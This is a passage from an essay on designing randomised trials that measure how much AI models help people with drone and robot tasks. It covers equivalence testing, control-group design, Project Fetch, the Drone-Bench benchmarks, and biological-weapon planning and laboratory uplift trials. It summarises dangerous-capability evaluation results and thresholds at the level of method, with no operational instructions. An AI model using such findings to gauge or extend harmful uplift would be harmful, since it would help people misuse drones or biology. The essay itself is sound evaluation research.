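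Organisers can learn about several time limits from one trial if they run the long session, record when each participant finishes, and calculate the success rate at six, nine and twelve hours. The six-hour figure won't exactly match a real six-hour study, because people who know they have all day may start more slowly, but it would show whether the uplift is mostly a matter of speed.

### What it takes to say "no uplift"

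In a study with an everyday-tools control, people in the control group use their own software and whichever AI models they normally use. Suppose 57% of them succeed, compared with 60% of a group that also has the new model. These are the same rates as in the unmatched earlier-model comparison, but here the groups match, so the true uplift is 3 points.

If the organisers recruit 100 people per group and observe exactly these rates, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +17 points. As in the first section's example, the result is not statistically significant but doesn't rule out a large gain.

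Researchers often misread a non-significant result as showing that there was no effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that between 76% and 85% of those that discussed a non-significant finding made this mistake.

The equivalence test that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for can support the claim that any effect is too small to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the most common version, called two one-sided tests:

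1. Before the trial, the researchers choose the range of differences that they would treat as negligible, for example −10 to +10 points.
2. They test whether the data rule out a true difference of +10 points or more.
3. They test whether the data rule out a true difference of −10 points or less.
4. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, they can conclude that the difference is negligible by their own definition.

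This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the range. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.

The conclusion can change a great deal with the size of the study, even if the observed rates stay at 57% and 60%:

| People per group | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a range of ±10 points |
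|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −11 to +17 points | −8 to +14 points | Inconclusive |
| 600 | −3 to +9 points | −2 to +8 points | Negligible, and no difference detected |
| 5,000 | +1 to +5 points | +1 to +5 points | A real difference, but negligible |

Only the studies with 600 and 5,000 people per group support the conclusion that the new model adds little. The study with 5,000 per group would also find that this small uplift is statistically significant.

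Organisers can plan for an equivalence test with nearly the same formula as before. They replace the difference in the denominator with the distance between the expected difference and the edge of the negligible range, and adjust the z-values. If the true uplift is 3 points and the edge is 10 points, the distance is 7 points, and the study needs about 610 people per group for 80% power. Narrowing the range to ±5 points cuts the distance to 2 points and raises the requirement to about 7,500 per group. A safety team that only cares about ruling out a large gain can skip the test on the negative side. This reduces the sample most when the true uplift is zero, from about 410 people per group to about 300 for the ±10 range.

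Choosing the equivalence range is the hardest part and probably the easiest to abuse. *Conditional equivalence testing*, a paper on publishing null results, explains that a claim of equivalence means nothing if the range is too wide and that researchers can rarely establish equivalence if it is too narrow. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a primer on the method, bases the range on the smallest effect the researchers would care about. In a drone study, researchers would therefore ask the decision-maker before the trial how many points of uplift would change the decision.

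An equivalence range in percentage points can also be far too wide when the baseline is low. *Safety and validity of extracorporeal fenestration and in situ fenestration*, the protocol for a trial of two surgical techniques, gives an expected 30-day death rate of about 3.8% for both groups and treats differences of up to 10 points as equivalent, so one technique could have more than three times the death rate of the other. In the marker task, a range of ±10 points is fairly modest with a baseline of 57%, but with the documents-only baseline of 5% it would include a model that triples the number of people who succeed. Organisers with a low baseline should choose a narrower range or also set a range for the ratio of the two success rates.

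Even a carefully chosen equivalence range can let uplift accumulate over a series of models, as it did with the six invented models that each added five points. A developer that uses equivalence tests for release decisions therefore still needs to compare its models occasionally with a fixed-date baseline.

An equivalence test also can't fix a comparison that breaks the matching rule. Suppose the organisers run the unmatched earlier-model comparison, in which the control group has the kit and the treated group doesn't, with 610 people per group. They would have about an 80% chance of passing the test and could report, with statistical support, that the new model's advantage over the old one is negligible. If they gave the treated group the kit and the older model too, they would find an 18-point advantage.

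## What robot and drone studies have compared models with

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published randomised trial of how much an AI model helps people with a drone task. The closest is a small trial with a robot dog, in which the control group had web access but no AI. Drone studies have instead compared models with existing human-written software, pass marks set by an engineer, or an estimate of the hours students once spent. These comparisons don't measure uplift, because nobody in the studies did the same task under the same conditions without the model.

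### Project Fetch and its web-only control

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) compared two randomly assigned teams of four Anthropic researchers and engineers. One team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the other had only the internet. None of them had much experience with robots. In one day in August 2025, each team had to drive a robot dog with a ready-made controller, connect its own computers to the robot, read the camera and the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and write a program for driving it. Finally, the robot had to find and fetch a beach ball without a person steering.

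The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the control team six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself, though the Claude team's robot could find it, walk to it and push it around.

Because people worked in teams, the trial has only one result for each group. Even if Claude had made no difference, the team using it would have had about a 50% chance of being faster. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample is small. It also reports that the control team expressed more negative emotion, with a p-value of 0.0017. With four people per team, the test it used can't give a p-value below about 0.02, so the analysis must have used units smaller than a person, perhaps stretches of conversation. Teammates affect each other's mood, so this result is much less certain than the p-value suggests.

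Claude's advantage was clearest in connecting to the robot. Wrong advice online held up the control team until the organisers gave it a hint. The control team had no connection by lunch and got lidar data only near the end of the day.

The hint makes the baseline hard to interpret. Every task after the opening drive needed a connection, so without the hint the control team might have completed very little. The six tasks it completed reflect web access plus a hint from someone who knew the answer, and the hint probably made Claude look less useful than it would have against the web alone. Organisers of a drone trial can set a time after which they give a working connection to anyone who lacks one, and report how many people needed it.

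Once the robot was connected, the control team was faster at writing the driving program and at tracking where the robot had been. If both teams had started with a connected robot, as they would with a prepared kit, Claude's advantage might have been much smaller. The Claude team's driving program took longer to write, but it showed the driver live video, while the control team had to steer by occasional still images. A study that measured only time would have found negative uplift on this task, even though the Claude team made the better program.

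The control team had also just lost a tool they used every day. All of them said it felt strange to work without Claude, and some felt their coding skills had declined. Anthropic expects a smaller gap among people who are less used to AI, because those with the model would need time to learn it and those without it would be less disoriented. The trial is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's staff lose when Claude is unavailable for a day than of what Claude adds for a hobbyist who has never used it.

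The teams' equipment also differed. The Claude team got the only standalone controller, while the control team had to install an app on a phone. Anthropic thinks this explains why the Claude team was faster in the opening phase, when it didn't use Claude. But the organisers also happened to give the Claude team a green ball, which put it at a disadvantage because the detector it had trained to look for green at first failed on the green artificial grass. Organisers of a simulated drone trial can avoid both problems by giving everyone the same aircraft and field.

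Participants on both Project Fetch teams guessed that the control team would do better in a quiz about the robot's software library. Project Fetch didn't test this, but Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a similar question with 52 developers. According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, the developers had to use an unfamiliar Python library, one group with an AI assistant and the other with documentation and web search. The AI group scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the control group scored about 65%. The AI group took 23 minutes on average and the control group took 25, which was not a significant difference.

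Both trials gave the control group web access, but only Project Fetch found a large gain in speed. One likely reason is that the Python library had accurate documentation, while some of the online advice about the robot was wrong. This is only a guess, because the models and task lengths also differed. If it is right, a web-only control group should do fairly well on drone subtasks with good manuals, such as flying a route, and worse on subtasks that involve connecting programs with out-of-date instructions.

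### What remains to compare when the model works alone

In the second phase of Project Fetch, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the same tasks, with no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The model's times are averages over three trials.

| | Four tasks that both teams completed | Those four and a fifth that the control team didn't complete |
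|---|---|---|
| Control team, August 2025 | 361 minutes | Not completed |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

These four tasks leave out the opening drive, so the better controller can't directly explain why the Claude team took half as long on them.

Opus 4.7 was about 38 times as fast as the control team, but this figure doesn't measure uplift, because no people used Opus 4.7 to do the tasks. The comparison also reuses people's times from the previous summer. This is a reasonable way to track progress, but by 2026 a person with the same robot could have used far better tools than the control team had.

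A human-only comparison also becomes less informative as models improve. The control team took 361 minutes. Claude Opus 4.1 helped its team save 180 of those minutes, and Opus 4.7 alone saved about 351, so a better model can save only about ten more. The speed ratio can still grow a lot. A model that took five minutes would be 72 times as fast as the control team, nearly double the figure for Opus 4.7, but it would save less than five more minutes.

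Much the same happens with success rates. If an organiser ran these four tasks as a trial with Opus 4.7, nearly everyone in the treated group would probably succeed by letting the model work, so the measured uplift would be roughly the share of the control group that failed. That share might be small if the control group had a prepared kit, and nearly the whole group if it had only manuals.

People still do better than the model at one step, bringing the ball back to the starting point. With practice, people steering by hand could nudge it there. Opus 4.7 could position the robot behind the ball and knock it, but too clumsily to bring it back, much like the team with Claude the year before. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch by itself. A new trial could include this step, because people can still contribute something there and a skilled person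 has shown that it is possible. Ilie and colleagues think that current models could probably do it with more time and better supporting software, so it may not stay hard for long.

### Drone-Bench and its reference solution

Anthropic moved from the robot dog to a drone in Project Pilot, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in the real world. The model had to write software that would make a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Anthropic chose this task because the same ability can help with search and rescue and can also be abused. Andon Labs then turned the task into a benchmark called Drone-Bench, which runs in simulation and has five subtasks:

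- Reconstruct: make a 3D model and an obstacle map from videos of the office.
- Localize: work out where the drone is on the map from its camera view.
- Navigate: plan a path between rooms and fly it.
- Detect: find the right person in the drone's video.
- Follow: keep that person in view as they move.

A model completes a subtask if it does at least as well as the reference solution. Andon Labs' staff built the reference solutions with AI coding agents, because human-only baselines increasingly fail to reflect how people write software. The staff were AI experts but not full-time roboticists.

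Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, and newer models generally got further on every subtask. By mid-2026, the best results were close to or above the reference on four subtasks, but only about 47% of the reference on Reconstruct. On a real drone, software from the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, detected and followed a person noticeably better than the reference did, but it couldn't get the drone from one room to another. Errors in its map led to errors in position and route, and on one flight the drone headed into a wall that the software had mistaken for a doorway.

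These results come from each model's best of ten attempts. On average across its runs, Fable 5 reached the reference on only three of the five subtasks.

Reporting the best of ten runs can make an unreliable model look dependable. If each run has a 20% chance of reaching the reference, the chance that at least one in ten does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Someone with a simulator can try ten versions and keep the one that works, so the best run is a fair guide to their result, but the average is a better guide for someone who has one flight.

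Drone-Bench measures what a model can do by itself, and nobody attempted the subtasks without AI, so its scores don't show how much a model adds to what people can do. A model that matches the reference might add almost nothing if most people could reach the same standard with free software and an older coding agent, or a great deal if people without it would never get a usable map.

The reference also depends on how much work Andon Labs put in. If its staff had spent another month improving the reference solutions, every model's relative score would have fallen, with no change in what the models or the public could do. This matters less for Anthropic's purpose. It wants to know when models working alone will reliably match a reasonable effort by people with modern tools, because it expects pressure to reduce human oversight at that point.

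The benchmark could still be a good starting point for an uplift study. It already has a simulator and automatic scoring, so organisers could randomly assign people to do the subtasks with or without the model, using a coloured marker in place of the person. They might want to score whether the drone reaches the marker and stays with it, rather than all five subtasks. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the launch thought the structure too rigid, because a person looking for someone would start walking long before they had a map. Andon Labs replied that having the model give the drone one movement at a time was too slow to follow anyone, and that models were very bad at it. That is a good reason to break the task up for models, but a control participant who finds a simpler method should get credit for it.

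Later models may change which methods are practical. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Andon Labs used it with a drone to find and follow particular people, according to El Colombiano's *El increíble alcance del GPT-6 Astra*. This too is evidence of capability, but an uplift study would still need people who attempted the task without the model.

### Flight control that people can already download

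Josh Holder, an aerospace engineer who works on autonomy, published a separate benchmark in 2026 with nearly the same name, DroneBench. His four tasks test control engineering, and the model works on them alone:

- System identification: experiment with an unknown simulated system and bring it to a target.
- Estimation: work out a drone's position and speed from occasional satellite fixes and motion-sensor readings.
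- End-to-end control: write a controller that flies a simulated drone to within 10 centimetres of a target.
- Model training: adapt an existing AI model so that it turns a picture of an arrow into a direction to fly.

Recent models succeeded more than half the time overall, and Holder reports that the success rate of Claude models rose from 20% to 60% in three months. Claude Opus 4.6 had some success on every task. It passed the training task easily, but Holder ran that task only once per model because it was expensive. He also made it easier than a real task by providing clear arrows and a ready-made function for producing training pictures.

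Two of the four DroneBench tasks cover functions that ArduPilot and PX4 already provide. Both autopilots estimate the aircraft's position and fly it to a point on the map, so a control group with a prepared kit would have these functions before the session began. In that trial, even a model that wrote a perfect estimator would give no uplift on the estimation subtask. If neither group could download anything, the same model could give a large uplift by replacing software that is free outside the study. A model with a high DroneBench score could therefore produce either result.

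Success on these tasks may still matter for uplift, because a model that understands position estimation could help someone find out why an autopilot is behaving strangely or adapt it to an unusual aircraft. But those are different tasks, and a study would have to test them directly.

Holder argues that if a model can often finish such tasks alone, it can easily help people who lack the expertise. He thinks this has already happened, and points to the halved times in Project Fetch. He also argues that the field isn't very hard, because the knowledge amounts to a few hundred lines of well-documented code, and that a motivated enough person could have managed all this in 2022. Models could help people who would also have succeeded without them if they mainly reduce the time and determination needed. The uplift would then be large in a one-day study and small in a study that lasted months.

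He bases the claim about 2022 on his own experience writing a solution to each task. Most took him an hour or two, but he does this work for a living. The high-school teams near the top of the 2022 student drone competition are better evidence because they had no chatbot. However, they had most of a school year and were unusually keen.

Holder would like harder tests that use real hardware and cover more of the whole job. These would show whether models can do the work outside a simulator, but not what people could have done in 2022. To test that, organisers would need a fixed-date baseline, with a control group that has the autopilots, detectors and tutorials of mid-2022 and no general-purpose AI model. The treated group would get the same things plus a current model. Participants should have at least a month and a reward for finishing, because the claim is about motivated people, and anyone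 who gives up should count as a failure.

Such a study would be expensive but feasible. If 70% of the control group and 90% of the treated group finished within the month, the earlier formula gives 59 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pay alone would cost $236,000 if each person worked 40 hours at $50 an hour. A control success rate of 70% would support Holder's claim about 2022. The claim would look much weaker if only a tenth of the control group finished, but a critic could still say that paid volunteers are less determined than the people Holder has in mind.

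### An AI-written ground station

*Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025) compares AI's work with people's. Peter Burke, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, had AI models write a complete ground station. He gave the instructions and reported the errors, but wrote no code. The program ran in a web browser, and a small computer on the drone could host it. In flight tests, it made the drone take off, fly to a point on the map and return. ArduPilot still flew the drone, and Burke thought writing an autopilot from scratch was beyond the models of the time.

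Burke's group had built a similar program, Cloudstation, over the previous four years. He estimates that it took about 2,000 hours of work, against about 100 for the AI-written version, which makes the new version about twenty times cheaper in human time. He didn't measure the 2,000 hours. He counted the students on each release, assumed that each worked nine hours a week for a ten-week term, and added a week or two of his own time:

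| Cloudstation release | People and terms | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six undergraduates, two terms | 1,080 |
| 2 | Three graduate students, two terms | 540 |
| 3 | One graduate student, two terms | 180 |
| 4 | Burke, one to two weeks | About 40 to 80 |

The sum is between 1,840 and 1,880 hours. His estimates for the stages of the AI project add up to 114 hours, so the ratio from his own figures is closer to sixteen.

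Other differences make even that ratio hard to attribute to AI. The students were taking a course, so they spent some of their hours learning. Cloudstation also had a login system and a database intended for groups of drones, which the AI-written program lacked. Most importantly, Burke already knew what a good ground station needed, because his group had spent years building one. A newcomer with the same models might have taken far longer. However, Burke spent much of the 100 hours waiting for the models to respond, and he thinks instant answers would have cut the total by a factor of two to four.

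For an uplift study, the choice of counterfactual matters more than any of these corrections. Few people who want to fly a drone would write a ground station, because Mission Planner and QGroundControl are free. The AI-written program saves no time compared with downloading one of them, though it can be used through a browser and can run on the aircraft. A fair trial would ask participants to add a feature like these, let both groups start from the free programs' code, and give the model to only one group.

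A single person's success with AI is even harder to interpret. In Mother Jones' *AI helped me build a killer drone* (2026), a reporter with no engineering background spent 11 months trying to build an autonomous drone with help from several chatbots. Nobody comparable spent 11 months with forums, tutorials and free autopilots instead, so readers can't separate what the chatbots contributed from what a determined person could have learned elsewhere in that time. The story is a reason to run a long trial with a control group. Vaccaro and colleagues also list missing control conditions among the weaknesses of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta's own studies of harmful uses.

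### Studies that compare models with one another

Most of the newer robot research that mentions a comparison compares models with each other. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports a November 2026 test in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how GPT-6 Astra briefly beat models designed for robots on another benchmark. These rankings help someone choose a model, but they contain no human baseline, so the best model could lead by a wide margin on a task that a beginner can do with free software.

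GPT-6 Astra can also specify a robot arm's exact movements, which earlier general-purpose models did badly, but it has to pause for seconds between them. If such models become fast enough to steer a drone, participants given the model could ask it to fly the aircraft instead of writing a program with its help. Organisers should decide before the trial whether to allow this, because it changes what the trial measures.

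The software around the model can matter as much as the model. In a separate experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, a group called Robocurve had Astra use robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With new tools that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts and typically took 4 minutes. Ten attempts per condition is a small sample, but the result is a reason for organisers to apply the matching rule to the tools around each group's model.

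METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a cleaner comparison, though not with robots. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached after eight, so METR estimates a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoids the recruitment trouble METR had in its study of open-source programmers. However, the pilot doesn't measure how much either model adds to what people could do without AI.

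A drone study could use the same method to compare two models. The task would need a score that can keep rising during the session, because a pass-or-fail result gives only one moment to compare. For the marker task, organisers could save each participant's program every half hour, later run each saved version on twenty simulated fields, and count how often the drone finds the marker. They could report how long the group with the new model took to match the other group's final score. A third group with the prepared kit and no AI model would show whether either model was much better than the free software alone.

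## What biology trials gave their control groups

Biology has many more uplift trials with human participants than robotics, largely because AI developers and governments worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Most of these trials use a web-only control. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that researchers should compare a model with the most easily accessible alternative. Anthropic takes that to be the internet. The same control may produce a much higher baseline in a drone study, because the internet also offers public drone software.

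### Plans and test questions

The early trials found little uplift. RAND, a US research institute, published an exercise in 2024 in which 15 teams played attackers planning a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with an AI model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). With 15 teams, the exercise could have detected only a very large difference. OpenAI made the same comparison in a 2024 trial with 100 people. The models in RAND's exercise dated from summer 2023, and Anthropic thinks better models explain why its own later trials found more uplift.

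In its 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had "basic internet resources", and the treated groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Outside experts graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reports uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

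Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more, or a difference of at least 80 points, would mean significant additional risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would be acceptable. With a control score of 25%, the trial could not have reached either of the higher limits, because even perfect plans from every treated participant would have given a ratio of 4 and a difference of 75 points. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the edge to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. The control group in a later Anthropic virology trial scored 0.27 on average, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. That score caps the ratio at 3.7, so the problem may have come up again.

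Anthropic also says it measures success relative to the tools available in 2023. GPT-4 came out in March of that year, so a strict 2023 baseline would include a capable chatbot. A control group without one is weaker than the comparison Anthropic describes, which probably makes the measured uplift larger.

Zhang and colleagues tested beginners on computer-based biology tasks. The control group used ordinary web search and was told to use the search engine's "Web" tab to avoid its AI summaries. Time limits ran from an hour and a half for a test question to 13 hours for the longest design task. Accuracy was about 5% in the control group and a little over 17% among beginners with models, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure, that beginners with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' chances of being right divided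 by their chances of being wrong.

The control group's scores stayed roughly level with more time, while the treated group improved on most tasks. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the control group scored 0.051 and the treated group 0.277. Experts, who also couldn't use AI models, scored 0.222 with only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The beginners in the control group evidently didn't know enough to use the web well, even with more time.

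Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a larger planning study that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. One group spent a day planning with a traditional search engine, another spent a day planning with the model, and a third planned with search on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The researchers confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological domain. The third group's improvement is hard to interpret, because a second day of work would probably improve a plan even without a model. The study needed a fourth group that revised its plans on the second day with search alone.

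The highest ratio comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times more likely to write feasible laboratory protocols with AI models than with the internet alone.

### Trials in a physical laboratory

Uplift has been smaller and less certain when people had to do the laboratory work themselves. In a 2024 pilot run by Anthropic, eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, and the internet-only participants did surprisingly well. The sample was too small to settle much, but Anthropic took the result as a hint that hard-to-describe skills may be less of an obstacle than many experts had assumed.

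*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory. Five could use the web and an OpenAI model, and the other five could use anything on the web except AI. The task took about three days, and each person could make up to two attempts. An expert helped anyone in either group who got stuck, so the control was somewhat stronger than web access alone.

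| How the researchers counted success | Control group | Group with the model | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Finished, and a laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

None of these differences is close to statistically significant (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.52 for the first row). But the control group's success rate rose from 20% to 60% after a second attempt and some expert advice, so a trial that stopped after one attempt would have measured a much larger uplift.

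The most informative trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of its kind. It ran for 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours per person) with 153 beginners. The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases. They could read forums but not post, and the organisers blocked AI tools, email and messaging apps. Nobody was allowed to study the tasks at home.

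Both groups got a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Everyone also took the same four-hour introduction to AI models before random assignment. The training was therefore not part of the difference between the groups, although the paper's description of the treatment mentions it only for the treated group.

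The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The planned success rates were far too high, and outside experts and skilled forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% for the control group and 27% for the treated group. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

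After seeing the data, the researchers pooled the trial's five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That interval includes both a modest harm and more than a doubling, so the result would not pass an equivalence test for "no uplift". The treated group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the treated group succeeded against 55% of the control group (one-sided p = 0.059).

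The researchers had expected a figure much lower than 55%, because they assumed that beginners would struggle with a task people traditionally learn from a mentor. But the control group did worse than expected on the harder tasks. Engineers' guesses about which drone subtasks beginners will fail may be just as unreliable.

In a post for METR (2026), one of the organisers argues that the trial was valuable partly because it established a baseline for what beginners can do, which experts had disagreed about. A drone study that finds no clear uplift could be valuable for the same reason. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. Most of the costs were fixed, so adding another model would have been fairly cheap.

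### Why similar controls gave different results

| Trial and outcome | What the control group had | Time | Control group | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planning trial, average score | Basic internet resources | Up to 2 days | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Computer-based tasks, accuracy | Web search without AI | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | About 5% | Over 17% | About 3.5 |
| Los Alamos pilot, finished within two attempts | Web without AI, and an expert when stuck | About 3 days per attempt | 60% | 80% | 1.3 |
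| Eight-week laboratory trial, all three main tasks | Web without AI, forums read-only | 156 hours | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| The same trial, growing cells | The same | Within the 156 hours | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |

The controls in this table are broadly similar, but the ratios range from below 1 to about 3.5. Differences between models explain little of that range, because the eight-week trial, the computer-based tasks and Anthropic's planning trial all included Claude Opus 4, and the first two also shared several models from OpenAI and Google.

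The kind of task probably explains more. A participant who has to write a plan or answer a question can hand in the model's answer with few changes. In a laboratory, the model can only give advice, and the participant has to do the work by hand. Participants in both groups of the eight-week trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The control group could also watch videos of someone doing the procedure, which reduced what the model could add.

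But hand skill can't be the whole explanation, because the control group did best on a task that seemed to depend on it. One of the tasks with the fewest successes required participants to select matching materials and analyse genetic sequences, which the models often got wrong. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the control group but chose the right ones about as often. Something similar could happen in a drone study if a model quickly names an autopilot, a simulator and a detector whose versions don't work together.

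Scoring also affects the results. A plan earns partial credit, so a model can raise most participants' scores. The main outcome of the eight-week trial gave no credit for completing only two of the three tasks. The trial therefore produced a ratio below 1 for the whole sequence but above 1 for most of its parts.

The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that few or none of the control group can complete. That prevents a ceiling effect, but the eight-week trial shows how easily it leads to a floor effect instead. A mix of easy and hard steps, scored separately, is safer. The Los Alamos researchers also recommend letting people attempt each segment of a task even if they failed the one before, which makes such a mix practical.

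### Skill that people can install

Each participant in a laboratory trial has to learn the manual skills. A video can shorten the learning, and the 55% success rate suggests it can shorten it a lot, but participants can't download the skill itself. Much of the skill of flying a drone, by contrast, comes with the autopilot.

A web-only control group is therefore likely to perform better in a drone study than in a laboratory trial. This is an inference from what the software does, since no published drone trial has had such a group. Project Fetch is partial evidence against it, because its web-only team still needed a hint to connect to the robot.

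Organisers could test the inference in a simulator. Each web-only participant would try to hold the drone over a fixed point twice, once with the autopilot's position hold and once by hand with automatic stabilisation switched off, in random order. If most succeed with the autopilot and few succeed by hand, the autopilot is making up for skill they lack. If they fail both times because they never got the autopilot running, the inference is wrong for beginners with that much time.

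It would also help to know where the control group fails. If the inference is right, most web-only participants should complete the flying subtasks, and most failures should occur in integration, such as getting camera images to the detector. A longer trial could then check whether the control group overcomes those failures, as a determined hobbyist might, or stays at the same level, as the control group did on the computer-based biology tasks.

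A stronger control group doesn't necessarily mean a small uplift. Every part of a simulator task is software, so a capable model could write the missing programs or even do the whole task, whereas in a laboratory it can't do physical work such as pipetting. The closest biology result is probably Zhang and colleagues' largest gain from models, which they found on a coding task.

A drone study with real aircraft would be more like the laboratory trials. Participants would have to make physical repairs and recognize faults from a vibration or a smell, which are skills neither group can download. A model could again only give advice. Uplift measured in a simulator may therefore be higher than the uplift for people who have to keep a real drone working, even if both studies give their control groups the same web access.

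## Running the control group and reporting what it had

The web-only control that most biology trials used is harder to arrange for a drone study, because participants must be able to install software on their computers, and anyone who can install an autopilot can also install a chatbot.

### How AI reaches a control group

| Route | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines that answer with AI | Block AI summaries and chatbots on the network, or tell participants to use plain web results | An engineer has to maintain the block, and an instruction depends on people remembering it |
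| Code editors that write code | Supply an editor with its AI features switched off | Participants lose their own settings and need time to learn the editor |
| AI-written forum posts, tutorials and code | Limit searches to pages from before a date, or allow everything and log it | A date limit removes current instructions |
| Participants' phones and home computers | Lockers, study phones and a one-day session | Devices, supervisors and no long trials |
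| AI models that run on the participant's computer | Block the sites that host them and log installed programs | Some of those sites also host object detectors |
| Treated participants | Separate rooms or separate days | More space and more staff |

Search engines are the easiest source of AI help to overlook, because a participant can read an AI summary without meaning to cheat. Zhang and colleagues only told control participants to avoid these summaries, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* blocked AI on both the devices and the network. A drone study would also have to check the documentation sites its participants need, since some software manuals now include a chatbot.

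Organisers need a rule about which code editor features count as AI. Ordinary completion, which lists the functions in a library as the user types, is much older than chatbots and should stay. Organisers should switch off the feature that writes whole lines or files, and stop participants from adding it back as an extension.

No filter can remove all AI-written material from the web. METR reported in February 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, wrote about 4% of the code changes saved on GitHub, and that figure covers only one AI tool. Some recent drone software presumably contains AI-written code too, and a control group would have to use old versions to avoid it all. But a chatbot-written tutorial can't answer follow-up questions, so it helps much less than the chatbot would. If the study is about what people can do with today's web, the organisers can reasonably leave this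 material in and say so.

The restricted laptops used in biology trials work for reading web pages but can't run a flight simulator and a detector, so drone participants need full computers and permission to install programs. A determined participant could then download an open-weight model and run it offline, where a network block has no effect. The organisers can log installed programs and check the log afterwards. If they block a site that hosts both chatbots and detectors, they should give participants another way to download the detectors.

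Participants also talk to each other. If someone in the treated group mentions at lunch which simulator version works, the control group gets AI help second-hand. In the biology trial, the two groups worked in separate spaces. Anthropic put both Project Fetch teams in one warehouse, where the Claude team's robot dog nearly ran into the other team's table, and Anthropic says this hurt the control team's morale.

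Incentives affect how much participants cheat. Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out AI use outside their platform, but they thought it unlikely because most people doing the written tasks were on site and earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good results. But McCaslin and colleagues point out that real users with a strong goal would be highly motivated, and that pay can change performance dramatically. A drone study could pay a bonus for each subtask and supervise participants more closely.

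Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without losing pay. This adds almost no work or expense. In the biology trial's exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants reported using AI, in at most a quarter of sessions. Excluding them didn't change any conclusion. Self-reports probably miss some use, so organisers should compare them with the logs.

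### Recreating the web of 2023

McCaslin and colleagues note that researchers can describe a control group without AI as having "2023 level online resources", a phrase they take from Anthropic. This is meant to exclude AI's influence from the baseline. They also warn that by 2025 parts of the internet already looked fairly different from how they did in 2023.

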